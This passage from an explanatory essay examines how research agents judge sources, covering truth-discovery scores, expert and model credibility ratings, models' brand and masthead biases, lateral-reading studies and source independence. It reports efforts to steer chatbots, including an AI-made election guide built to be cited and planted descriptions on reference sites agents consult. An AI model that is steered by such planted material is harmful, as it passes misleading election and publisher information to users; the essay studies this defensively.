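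1. Assume that every site is right 80% of the time.
2. For each fact, calculate how probable each competing value is, given which sites state it.
3. Reset each site's accuracy to the average probability of the values it states.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Step 2 is a likelihood-ratio calculation. If a site's accuracy is *A* and a fact has *n* possible wrong values, the site states the true value with probability *A* and any particular wrong value with probability (1 − *A*)/*n*. Its report therefore supports the stated value over a rival by a ratio of *An*/(1 − *A*). With *n* = 10, the setting Dong and colleagues used, the ratio is 190 for a site with an accuracy of 0.95 and 15 for a site with an accuracy of 0.6. Two of the weaker sites that agree would outweigh the stronger one, by 225 to 190, provided that neither copied the other. Many sites do copy, and Dong and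 colleagues had no way to detect copying among billions of pages.

The software also misread pages, far more often than the pages themselves were wrong. In the paper's illustration, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. Five extraction programs read all eight pages and together produce 12 readings for each country. To handle this, the method also estimates how reliable each program is. Three mostly agree, so it treats the stray Kenyan readings from the other two as probable misreadings.

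The researchers applied the method to 2.8 billion statements and produced scores for 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. The scores were almost unrelated to PageRank. All 15 gossip sites fell in the less accurate half. The researchers also drew 100 sites from those scoring above 0.9 and checked a sample of each site's statements by hand. They judged 85 trustworthy, and only 20 of those had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that relied on links would rank many accurate sites low just because they are obscure.

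Still, this could not replace reputation for a research agent. The collection had more than two billion pages, and at most about 6% of them got a score. Twelve of the 100 sampled sites stated mostly trivial facts, such as that each film on a Hindi film site is in Hindi. The score also concerns facts like nationality and birthplace, and a site could get all of those right and still be unreliable on whether a congestion charge cleans the air.

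The method does offer a practical answer to the generality problem. When a page yields fewer than five statements, the software can pool it with other pages from the same website. Pooling made the estimates more accurate when the method started with no known answers but slightly less accurate when the researchers supplied some.

### Why use reputation at all?

An agent can look up a publisher's rating in a fraction of a second, without opening the page. A reputation like that of Reuters is also hard to fake, because an attacker can register a website in minutes but can't produce decades of reporting that other people have relied on and checked. A well-regarded publisher also loses more when it gets caught in an error. Reputation is a much better guide to the few publishers that nearly everyone knows than to the thousands of middling sites that few people recognize.

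Expert raters also agree with each other more than their different methods would suggest. Lin and colleagues compared six sets of ratings, which together cover 11,520 sites. The raters used different scales and criteria, some scoring bias and others transparency or factual accuracy. Every pair of sets was positively correlated, at between 0.32 and 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The sets overlap only partly (one team of fact-checkers rated 60 sites and NewsGuard 8,178), so the researchers filled in the missing ratings statistically and found that a single scale accounted for 68% of the variation. They take this as a sign that the differences in quality between sites may be real.

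Although raters put sites in a similar order, the same cut-off can exclude very different shares of the sites they rate. On a common scale from 0 to 1, a cut-off of 0.6 would exclude 80% of the sites the fact-checkers rated but only 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes Media, another rating organisation. Much of that gap arises because the fact-checkers rated mostly poor sites, but raters also disagree about particular publishers. The news site Common Dreams, for example, gets 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 from the fact-checkers. An agent that discards every site below a cut-off will therefore discard different sites depending on whose ratings it uses. Ratings are safer to use as a rough ordering, especially for the sites at the top and bottom.

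The raters could also share a bias. Lin and colleagues concede that averaging the ratings wouldn't remove it, which is one reason it matters who controls the ratings. They didn't compare any rating with a publisher's record of true and false claims, so the agreement between ratings is only indirect evidence of accuracy.

### Where reputation runs out

A site's score covers everyone who writes for it, on every subject. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that quality varies within almost every site, and that poor sites often reprint articles from better ones such as the Associated Press. An agent that skips a page because of the site's low score may therefore miss a good article.

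A publisher's reputation is even less useful for platforms. Lin and colleagues excluded YouTube, Medium, WordPress and nine other sites from their analysis because people don't usually think of them as news sites. But YouTube was one of the two leading sites in the results ChatGPT received in Amani and colleagues' study of donated conversations. A rating of the whole website is nearly meaningless for such material, so the agent has to judge the account that posted it.

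Most of the web has no rating. Lin and colleagues' list was, as far as they knew, the largest of its kind when it came out, but the collection that Dong and colleagues analysed contained pages from 26 million websites, about 2,300 times as many as the list covered. Most of those were not news sites, but research agents need more than news. A hospital's guidelines, an air-quality laboratory's data and a retired engineer's blog will usually be unrated. If the agent treats a missing score as bad, it loses these sources, and publishers that already have a reputation face less competition. If it treats a missing score as average, a site set up last week starts with the same standing as a laboratory that has published measurements for 20 years.

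Ratings also go out of date, because they describe a publisher as it was at its last review. And anyone can imitate a publisher's name. Forged institutional pages copy the real site's logo and layout and use a web address that differs from the real one by a letter or the domain ending.

### What models know about publishers

A language model can usually rate a publisher's credibility without consulting a table of ratings. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, tested how good these ratings are. In the 2025 version, they gave nine models only the addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked each model to rate every site's credibility from 0 to 1, or answer −1 if it had no information about the site.

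The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 with each other but only 0.50 with human experts' ratings, which came from Lin and colleagues' combined list. The 0.50 is respectable, since individual raters on that list sometimes correlate with each other at only 0.32. The gap between 0.79 and 0.50 is more worrying, because it means that models from OpenAI, Google and Meta rate some publishers similarly to each other but differently from the experts.

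Within each company's range, the larger models more often answered that they didn't know a site, while the smaller ones were more likely to guess. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which is at aldf.org, though nobody had set out to deceive them. An answer of "I don't know" is more useful to an agent than a guess, because the agent can then find out.

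Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, gave six models the text of 2,286 news homepages and asked them to classify each site as reliable or unreliable. The models caught between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard rated unreliable. They did worse with the sites it rated reliable, and the least accurate model, Llama 4 Maverick, called 35% of those unreliable.

The harm from wrongly flagging reliable sites depends on what share of the sites an agent finds are unreliable. Suppose a model flags 95% of unreliable sites and 35% of reliable ones, and an agent finds 100 unreliable sites and 900 reliable ones. The model flags 95 of the unreliable sites and 315 of the reliable ones. If the agent drops every flagged site, about three-quarters of the sites it drops are reliable. In the experiment, nearly half the sites were unreliable, so the same error rate looked much less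 harmful.

Among sites that NewsGuard considers reliable, the models also misjudged right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Yang and Menczer likewise found a liberal bias in all nine models they tested. When they told a model to answer as a Democrat or a Republican, its ratings shifted in favour of outlets on that side, so an agent's instructions can change how it rates publishers, even if the instructions don't mention any.

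Reading the homepage added little. When Loru and colleagues repeated the test with only the address, GPT-4o mini's F1 score fell from 0.79 to 0.77 and Gemini 1.5 Flash's fell from 0.86 to 0.78. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The models seem to have based their verdicts mostly on what they already associated with the name.

That may still be better than most readers can do. Loru and colleagues also asked 50 Italian volunteers to judge Italian news sites after browsing the homepage and up to two articles. The volunteers' verdicts were not meaningfully related to NewsGuard's, while those of an agent built on Gemini 2.0 Flash were, although the agent too was harsh on reliable sites.

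### The same words under another name

Asking a model to rate a source doesn't show how the rating affects its work. Early evidence suggested that credibility had little effect on models' answers. Wan and colleagues gave models from 2023 two passages with opposite answers to a question and recorded which answer each model adopted. Adding scientific references to a passage or making its tone more neutral either had no effect or made it less persuasive. Adding an opening sentence that said the text was about the question made it more persuasive. But the researchers had removed the web addresses, so the models had no publisher's name to use.

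Khan and colleagues gave 12 models pairs of texts labelled with source names. A model with no preference among sources would pick each name about half the time, but these models often didn't, and their preferences depended on the subject. They chose a paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health, and 19% of the time when it was computer vision. They chose the retailer Best Buy in 97% of electronics comparisons and 51% of grocery ones. Reputation should depend on the subject in this way, and a single score for a whole site can't reflect that. The models adjusted less for news outlets, and their adjustments were sometimes wrong. For example, for papers on computational linguistics, they ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist conference on machine translation.

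Khan and colleagues also asked the models which sources they preferred, but the models' answers often didn't match the sources they chose. A developer who wants to know which publishers an agent favours therefore has to observe which ones it chooses.

A model's preference for a publisher can weaken when the publisher's name is altered. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it saw the full name, but in only 53% when it saw the account name @apfactcheck. It apparently didn't connect the two. When an alternative name looked more like the original, models usually kept their preference. This helps the real publisher, but Khan and colleagues warn that it also helps anyone who imitates it.

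When the researchers replaced names with credentials, the models consistently preferred journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. They weighed some other credentials oddly. Some models preferred news accounts with fewer followers, and models reacted differently to an outlet's age depending on whether the text gave the founding year or the number of years since.

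In a more realistic test, Khan and colleagues used 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same story. Each model saw one article of each kind and picked one. Most models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlet names, the models picked right-leaning articles much more often under left-leaning or centrist names, so the names accounted for much of the preference. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference.

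Familiarity doesn't fully explain these preferences. The researchers counted how often outlets' names appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten collections of training text. Fox News appeared often, but the models ranked it low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often and ranked high. So the models seem to have learned something about what people say of each outlet, though nobody has yet traced how.

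An agent that reads web pages as images reacts to logos as well. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed models screenshots of identical news articles under different mastheads and asked whether the source was credible. The odds that Qwen2.5-VL-7B would answer "yes" were above 500 to 1 under the *New York Times* masthead and nearly 1 to 100 under the *National Enquirer*'s. Its ranking of eight outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's, though with so few outlets the true correlation could be as low as 0.26. The model also rated the *Daily Mail* too highly.

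Liao and Cao then wrote well-sourced and badly sourced versions of the same articles. The masthead affected the model's verdict about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the sourcing, and the model still judged a badly sourced article credible if it appeared under a respected masthead. Naming an author had no such effect. In the earlier example of the transport reporter with a poor record on air pollution, a model like this would judge the article by the newspaper rather than by the reporter's record. Here, a prompt against bias did reduce the masthead's influence, and by more than the 41% reduction from the researchers' own technique of altering the model's internal activity. How well an instruction to ignore a source works may therefore depend heavily on the model, the task and the wording.

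### When a name fills a gap

In an October 2026 study, Song and colleagues tested agents that run their own searches, comparing items that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the results. All 12 models preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, a similar shop. Ten preferred the hotel site Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia. Relabelling an item with a favoured source's name raised the rate at which models chose it by 9 to 21 percentage points for scholarly papers and by 19 to 65 points for shopping.

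To see how training could produce this, Song and colleagues invented pairs of rival shops, such as Kelto and Varnis, and trained three small models to pick the better of two products. In one version, the first shop of each pair sold the better product in 80% of the training examples. When the trained models were later given two equally good products, they picked that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time. They had learned the shop's reputation from the examples, without any instruction to trust it.

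The models had correctly learned that the shop usually had the better product. This would have been useful if they couldn't tell how good the products were. But the quality was in plain view, and they kept relying on the shop's reputation even though it added little information. Likewise, a journal's name should add little to an agent's estimate if the agent can see a study's data and method, but it deserves more weight if the agent can see only the abstract.

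Song and colleagues found some support for this in the models' own explanations. When a product page omitted the price, models sometimes justified choosing a favoured shop on the grounds that it was usually cheap. So the researchers tried several remedies on five models, which had been choosing the favoured shop's product between 69% and 96% of the time:

- Adding the same acceptable price to both products lowered that rate in every model, by 3 to 28 percentage points.
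- Telling the model that a shop's web address has no bearing on price changed the rate by at most 1.3 points.
- Telling the model that the other shop is usually cheap lowered the rate by 7 to 23 points.

The instruction about the other shop replaces one assumption with another, which may be false, and it requires the designer to know in advance which source the model disfavours. Supplying the missing fact is the sounder remedy, but it only partly worked. Even when both prices were visible, the models chose the favoured shop's product between 59% and 94% of the time.

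Retraining did more to reduce brand preference. Three small models initially chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress in 54% to 63% of equal comparisons. After training on examples in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, they chose it in 50% to 52%. To do the same for publishers, a developer would need many pairs of claims with known answers, and would have to decide which preferences between publishers the model should keep. A model can reasonably start with no preference between Amazon and eBay, but it should trust a national statistics office more than a content farm.

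Hiding the source's name and address takes less effort, and it weakened the preferences in Song and colleagues' tests. A research agent could compare two studies with the journals' names hidden, list what the text leaves unclear, and only then use the names to help with those points. Nobody in these studies tried that on factual claims.

The studies also differ a good deal in the age of the models they tested.

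| Study | Models tested | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | LLaMA-2, Vicuna, WizardLM, GPT-4, Claude Instant | Answer from two conflicting passages |
| Yang and Menczer | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, o1-mini, three Llama 3.1 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro | Rate news sites from their addresses |
| Loru and colleagues | DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 | Judge news sites from their homepages |
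| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4.1-Mini, GPT-4.1-Nano and ten small open models | Choose between texts under different names |
| Liao and Cao | Seven open models that read images, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Judge screenshots of articles |
| Song and colleagues | GPT-5.6-Luna, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini-3.7-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, Qwen3.5-27B and six older models | Search for products, hotels and papers |

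Only Song and colleagues tested models released in 2026, several of them lightweight versions and none a Claude model. The comparisons with human raters all used older models. Larger models had stronger source preferences in both Khan and colleagues' tests and Liao and Cao's. In Liao and Cao's tests, their ranking of outlets was also closer to the human one. If this trend continues, the strongest models may reflect publishers' reputations more accurately than the models in the table, but be less able to set them aside when a page gives a reason to.

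## What does checking a source against other sites add?

An agent can look up a publisher it doesn't know on other sites. Professional fact checkers do this by habit, and *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) describes how. They leave an unfamiliar page almost at once and look up its publisher in new browser tabs, rather than reading down the page (vertical reading). The method is called lateral reading because the tabs sit side by side. A rating from an organisation like NewsGuard can save the agent this lookup, but most sites don't have one.

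One fact checker in the study had to judge an article on school bullying from the American College of Pediatricians. He spent eight seconds on the site before typing the organisation's name into Google. Its Wikipedia entry described a socially conservative group, founded in 2002 to protest against a larger body's support for adoption by gay couples. After a minute and twenty seconds he went back to the article, which advised schools not to single out any group for protection. He now took this to include gay pupils, and said he would never have known that from the article alone.

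Teachers have also used checklists that keep the student on the page. *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) contrasts lateral reading with a popular checklist, the CRAAP test, which has students examine a page's currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. These are sensible criteria, but a student who never leaves the page has to judge them from material the publisher chose. A lobbying group can write a bland "About" page, cite real journals and hire a good designer for very little money. If dishonest sites have these features about as often as honest ones, the features have a likelihood ratio near 1 and the reader learns almost nothing from them. The group has much less control over what a newspaper writes about it.

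### Fact checkers, historians and students

Wineburg and McGrew watched 45 people think aloud while evaluating live websites. Ten were professional fact checkers, ten were historians with doctorates, and 25 were first-year undergraduates at Stanford. The researchers included historians because they evaluate sources for a living. All participants were free to leave the page and search.

In the bullying task, participants compared the College's article with one from the American Academy of Pediatrics. The Academy has 64,000 members and publishes the field's main journal. The College has an estimated 200 to 500 members, and a former director of the National Institutes of Health has accused it of quoting his book out of context.

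Another task used minimumwage.com, which argued that raising American wages to Danish levels would increase food prices and reduce the number of jobs. The site describes itself as a project of the Employment Policies Institute, a self-described nonprofit research organisation. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both. Anyone who hadn't found the institute after five minutes got three more minutes and a hint that someone else was paying for the site.

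In the last task, participants had to find out who paid the legal fees of nine school students who sued California over teacher tenure. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur. Participants scored higher if they found his name in an established news source and confirmed it in another.

| Result | Fact checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for judging the College (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
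| Score for judging the Academy (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Average time before leaving the College's page, among those who left | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| Score on minimumwage.com before any hint (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Traced minimumwage.com to the public relations firm | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |
| Average time to find who paid for the lawsuit | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |
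| Score on the lawsuit (0 to 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Every fact checker found the Academy more reliable, while 60% of the students chose the College. Seven of the ten historians mentioned the College's references as a point in its favour. Most of those references were to real journals, but one was to an online dictionary and two to Yahoo News blogs.

The fact checkers were slowest on the lawsuit. They read through the search results before opening any, a habit Wineburg and McGrew call click restraint, and then confirmed the name elsewhere. One student took 34 seconds to find the correct name, Welch, on a site that a teachers' union had set up to argue its side of the case. He accepted it without comment, although he had no good way of knowing it was right.

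Leaving a site to check it elsewhere isn't enough if the search is poor. One historian tried to investigate minimumwage.com by typing its name into Google as ordinary words, and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. She added "conservative?" and got more of the same organisation's results, then gave up and went back to reading the site.

The groups were small, and the fact checkers already knew a lot about which outlets lean which way. The scoring also favoured their method. A participant got full marks on the minimum-wage task for naming the public relations firm, whether or not the article was right about Danish prices. So the study is good evidence that lateral reading is a quick way to find out who is behind a site, but it doesn't measure how often readers end up with true beliefs about the site's claims. An agent that finds out who paid for a lobbying firm's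 report should give the report less weight, as with the company-sponsored drug studies. The figures could still be accurate, so the agent then needs other evidence on the claim itself.

### What a lookup is worth

Suppose an agent finds a report that the congestion charge cut nitrogen dioxide, on a site it has never seen before. Half of such sites are good, and report true claims 90% of the time and false ones 10% of the time. The other half are worthless and report the claim whether or not it is true. An agent that can't tell which kind it has found must average over the two:

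probability of the report if the claim is true = ½ × 0.90 + ½ × 1 = 0.95

probability of the report if the claim is false = ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 1 = 0.55

likelihood ratio = 0.95 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 1.7

For a claim that starts at even odds, the report alone raises the probability to 63%. If a lookup then shows that the site is good, the ratio becomes 0.90 ÷ 0.10 = 9 and the probability rises to 90%. If the lookup shows that the site is worthless, the ratio is 1 and the probability returns to 50%.

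Suppose good sites and worthless sites each get a different set of 100 claims, half of them true. The good sites report 45 of their true claims and 5 of their false ones, while the worthless sites report all 100 of theirs. An agent that accepts every report accepts 150 claims, 55 of them false. If it looks up each site and accepts only reports from the good ones, it accepts 50 claims, 5 of them false. It also loses the 50 true claims on the worthless sites, but it had no way to tell them from the 50 false ones there.

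Two-thirds of the 150 reports come from worthless sites, although only half the sites are worthless. An agent should therefore be more suspicious of an unknown site if it found the site by searching for a claim that the site makes.

Real lookups make mistakes, and these are expensive. The table assumes that a lookup is equally accurate for both kinds of site.

| Accuracy of the lookup | Likelihood ratio if it finds the site good | Likelihood ratio if it finds the site worthless |
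|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 6.2 | 1.04 |
| 100% | 9 | 1 |

At 80% accuracy, one in five of the sites that pass is worthless. This cuts the ratio from 9 to 3.3, because a worthless site repeats every false claim it encounters.

Sometimes a lookup isn't worth doing. If a claim has a 1% chance of being true before the lookup, a supporting report from a good site raises that to only about 8%. The agent wouldn't state the claim as fact at either probability, so it can skip the lookup unless it plans to combine the report with others.

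### Teaching the habit

Fact checkers look up sources for a living, and several teams have tested whether students can learn to do it in a few hours.

Brodsky and colleagues studied a civics course at an American public university, where 136 students had lessons and homework on lateral reading and a comparison group of 94 had the ordinary course with the same instructors. Before and after, students in both groups judged four pieces of online content and explained their reasoning. They scored 4 on a problem if they searched elsewhere and reached the right verdict, and 3 if they searched elsewhere but reached the wrong one.

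Both groups started at about 1.2. Afterwards the taught students averaged 2.22 and the others 1.15. The taught students had 5.66 times the odds of a higher score (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 13.7). Each homework assignment a student attempted multiplied the odds by another 1.62, so the combined figure for a student who attempted two is about 15. However, keener students probably did more homework and might have improved more without it.

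Even so, the taught students got full marks on only about one problem in four. They did best on suspected fake news, where 44% got full marks, compared with 1% of the untaught students. They did worst on material from interest groups, such as a mining association's video about coal technology, where 14% got full marks. Readers can often find a fake story debunked on a fact-checking site, but with an interest group they have to work out what its interest implies.

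Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021), in another paper called *Lateral reading*, found the same difficulty in an online nutrition course with four one-hour modules. One question asked whether a website that disputes the scientific consensus on climate change was trustworthy. A search would show that fossil fuel companies had funded the site. Before the course, 3 of 87 students left the site to check. Afterwards 67 did, but only 36 of them correctly questioned the site's credibility. The other 31 either decided it was credible or rejected it for irrelevant reasons. Scores on the whole test rose from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13, a gain about 1.25 times the standard deviation of the individual gains. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

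*Measuring what matters* reports a similar pattern among ninth-grade biology students who had five lessons. Out of 109 answers about a climate website, 8 showed signs of lateral reading before the lessons and 67 did afterward. Some students found that Exxon Mobil had funded the site and took this as a sign that it could be trusted. The analysis was meant to test the questions rather than the teaching, which Wineburg and colleagues had evaluated in a separate school study published in 2022.

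In all three trials, students picked up searching more readily than interpreting what they found. A developer can use one line of instructions to make an agent search for every publisher, but counting the searches won't show whether the agent then gives less weight to a climate site with oil funding.

### Having a machine do it

In 2024, the computer scientist Michael Schlichtkrull proposed that language models write "media background checks," short summaries of what is known about an outlet's reliability and leanings. A person or another model could read the summary before relying on the outlet. His examples came from Media Bias/Fact Check.

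A larger test, a track called DRAGUN, followed in 2025 at TREC, a series of search-system evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems*, by the track's organisers (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, 2026), describes it. Teams built systems to help readers judge 30 news articles from 28 outlets. For each article, a system had to produce ten questions that a careful reader should investigate, a 250-word report on what the reader should know, or both. It had to take its evidence from a fixed collection of 11 million web documents.

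Three assessors researched each article on the open web, reading laterally, and one of them merged the results into a list of up to ten questions with short answers. Essential questions were worth 4 points, useful ones 2 and background ones 1. For an article from the technology site The Verge, one essential question was what The Verge is. It had three answers: that Vox Media owns the site, that it leans slightly left but has a high factual rating, and that it had failed no fact checks in five years. A report that gave the first answer in full and part of the second, and left out the third, would get

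4 × (1 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 3 = 2 points

The systems missed most of the expected answers. Across 840 reports from eight teams, the assessors found 5.0% of the answers fully present, 7.8% partly present and 86.4% absent. The average list had about 18 answers, so a typical report fully covered one and partly covered one or two more. Reports contradicted only 0.8% of the answers, so leaving answers out was a much bigger problem than getting them wrong.

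Part of the shortfall comes from the rules. The assessors used the whole web while the systems had a fixed collection, and no report could fit every answer into 250 words. But the systems were better at working out what to ask about a source than at finding the answers. Their questions covered the lists better than their reports did, and the teams' pooled questions would have covered most lists well.

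In *From Questions to Trust Reports*, Alwasiak, Ateia and colleagues (2026) had a small OpenAI model write questions about each publisher's owners, funding and editorial policies. The system ran a search for each question, ranked the results by relevance, and gave priority to pages from sites that scored at least 0.7 on Lin and colleagues' combined list of ratings. A model then wrote a report from those pages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reports averaged about 0.08, and nine of the 30 scored zero.

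The system scored any site missing from the list of ratings as zero, including local papers and trade magazines that may have the best account of a small publisher. The team also used a cheap model and ran out of time to add a planned step for correcting its questions. A current research agent with live search would probably do much better. This is now easier to test because the organisers have released an automatic judge whose ranking of the report systems closely matches the human one (Kendall's τ = 0.872, where 1 is perfect agreement).

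### Local newspapers that aren't

During the 2026 American midterm campaign, NewsGuard's analysts checked whether seven chatbots would cite websites that political groups had set up to look like local newspapers. They published the audit in *Politico* on September 25. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of 168 answers cited at least one such site. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

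ChatGPT cited these sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, those rates represent 17 and 7 answers out of 24, so the ranking of the chatbots in between could easily change in another test. The questions concerned 12 sites that NewsGuard had picked, six left-leaning and six right-leaning, so the overall rate doesn't apply to election questions in general. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had been publishing much more.

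NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results, because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. But a reader could check the central finding, that the answers didn't say who was behind the sites, without using NewsGuard's ratings.

Looking up the site would have helped in at least one case. The Alaska Independent registered its web address on May 30. On August 7 a real local paper, the Juneau Independent, reported that American Independent Media was behind it, and that the Republican-aligned group One Nation was behind a rival, The Alaska Navigator. That article had been online for seven weeks when the audit came out, but in the ten weeks between the site's registration and the article, a search might well have found nothing.

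Finding nothing about a source on other sites can also be informative. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes another set of sites, of unknown origin, that targeted important races for the House of Representatives. ChatGPT used them in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them. A real newspaper usually leaves traces on other sites, such as records of its reporters' earlier jobs and mentions of its stories in rival papers. If an agent finds no trace of a supposed local paper, it should trust the paper less. A lack of coverage is weaker evidence against a retired engineer's blog, which may be sound even if no other site mentions it.

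NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a test carried out with NewsGuard, found that chatbots failed less often than search engines, but it defined failure differently for each. A chatbot failed if it repeated a false story or let a false premise stand, and a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. The chatbots mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search results linked to them. So a chatbot can reject a false story and still cite the outlets that spread it.

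### When looking things up makes matters worse

Searching online can increase belief in false news, as Kevin Aslett and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*). *Online search is more likely to lead students to validate true news* (2023) describes an experiment in which students judged six news items before and after searching online. Searching helped them confirm true items more than it helped them reject false ones.

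Elsweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, say that the effect is strongest when people search with words taken from the article. A false story often has distinctive phrases, and the pages that contain them are mostly copies of the story. Careful outlets may never have covered it. A searcher may count the matching results as support, although the same results would have come up if the story were false.

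This is a serious objection to telling people or agents just to search more. It applies less to lateral reading as the fact checkers practised it, because they searched for the organisation rather than the story, read the list of results before opening any, and skipped those from the organisation itself. Elsweiler and colleagues also found that successful searches involved several queries and returned better results, but prompts on the search page encouraging better habits had little effect on people. An agent may be easier to change. Its designer can have it search for the publisher's name in quotation marks with words such as "funding" or "owned by", exclude the publisher's own site from the results, and write at least one query that avoids the article's vocabulary. None of these studies tested these steps on a research agent.

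Another objection is that lateral reading only moves the trust to other sites. The fact checker who looked up the College relied on Wikipedia, and the assessors for DRAGUN supported their answers about The Verge with Wikipedia and Media Bias/Fact Check. If those sites are wrong about a publisher, everyone who relies on them will be wrong in the same way.

That is true, but using reference sites makes the problem smaller. Nobody can check the record of every publisher an agent might meet, but a developer can check a few reference sites thoroughly by comparing a sample of their statements about publishers with court records, company filings and published corrections. An agent can then use each checked site for thousands of lookups. A reader can also use a reference site without relying on its statements alone. One fact checker learned from SourceWatch, a wiki about lobbying, that the Employment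 Policies Institute was a front group. She then followed its citation to a National Public Radio story about a *New York Times* reporter who had visited the institute and seen no sign of an office. In the civics course, the taught students reported using Wikipedia more than the untaught students did, but they didn't trust it significantly more.

People who want to mislead agents can also target the sites where agents look things up. They can edit pages that are open to anyone, or build a new reference site. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes *Washington Post* tests of the Ballot Brief, an election guide that one man made with AI to influence chatbots. Copilot cited it in 75% of its answers about the election and ChatGPT in 22%. Claude at first used established nonprofit voter guides, but by the second round of tests it often linked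 to the Ballot Brief too.

In the earlier example, a perfect lookup raised the likelihood ratio of a good site's report to 9. If half of the worthless sites manage to plant a favourable description where the agent looks, a third of the sites that pass are worthless and the ratio drops to 2.3. That is only slightly better than the 1.7 of an agent that never looks. An agent can recover some of the benefit by looking in two places that a publisher would have to corrupt separately. Choosing the reference sites before the search begins also helps, because an agent that picks them from the search results is using one unknown site to check another.

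## When do agreeing sources count as separate evidence?

Checking a second source helps an agent only if that source could have given a different answer. If two reference sites took their description of a publisher from the same press release, the second site adds no evidence. The same can happen with sources for the claim itself. An agent that finds the fall in nitrogen dioxide on the transport authority's site, in a newspaper and on a local news site may have only one piece of evidence, because the other two may have repeated the authority's claim.

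The kind of independence that matters here is conditional independence. Two sources are conditionally independent if an agent that already knew whether the claim was true could not predict what one says any better by learning what the other says.

The definition has to mention the truth of the claim because good sources often agree even when neither has influenced the other. Zach Barnett, in *Belief Dependence* (2019), imagines two students, Beth and Chad, who each answer five out of every six logic questions correctly. Even if they have never met, they must agree at least two-thirds of the time, because both are usually right. An agent should discount agreement only when it has some other cause, such as copying or a shared instrument.

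### Three reports of one claim

The congestion charge claim again starts at a probability of 20% (odds of 1 to 4), but now three sources report it. Each source had an 80% chance of reporting the claim if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 4 on its own.

If the three are conditionally independent, the agent multiplies the ratios:

1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16, a probability of 94%

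If the second and third sources always copy the first, they repeat its report whether or not the claim is true. Each then has a ratio of 1:

1/4 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 1, a probability of 50%

Usually the agent doesn't know which case it is in. Suppose each of the later sources has a 50% chance of having copied the first and otherwise did its own work. Once the first source has reported the claim,

probability that the second reports it if it is true = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.80 = 0.90

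probability that the second reports it if it is false = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.60

likelihood ratio = 0.90 ÷ 0.60 = 1.5

The same goes for the third source, so the result is

1/4 × 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a probability of 69%

| Chance that each later source copied the first | Ratio each one adds | Probability of the claim after three reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 94% |
| 10% | 2.9 | 90% |
| 25% | 2.1 | 82% |
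| 50% | 1.5 | 69% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 59% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% |

Even a small chance that a later source copied an earlier one makes it much weaker evidence. If that chance is 25%, the later source is twice as likely to repeat a false claim (40% instead of 20%) but only slightly more likely to repeat a true one (85% instead of 80%). At 50%, an agent would need seven such sources to match the evidence from two independent ones.

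The calculation assumes that whether the second source copied is independent of whether the third did. Often, though, the agent is unsure about a single press release that either both sources used or neither did. In that case the two later reports together have a ratio of (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.64) ÷ (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.04), or about 1.6, and the claim's probability reaches only 61%.

### Can a follower add evidence?

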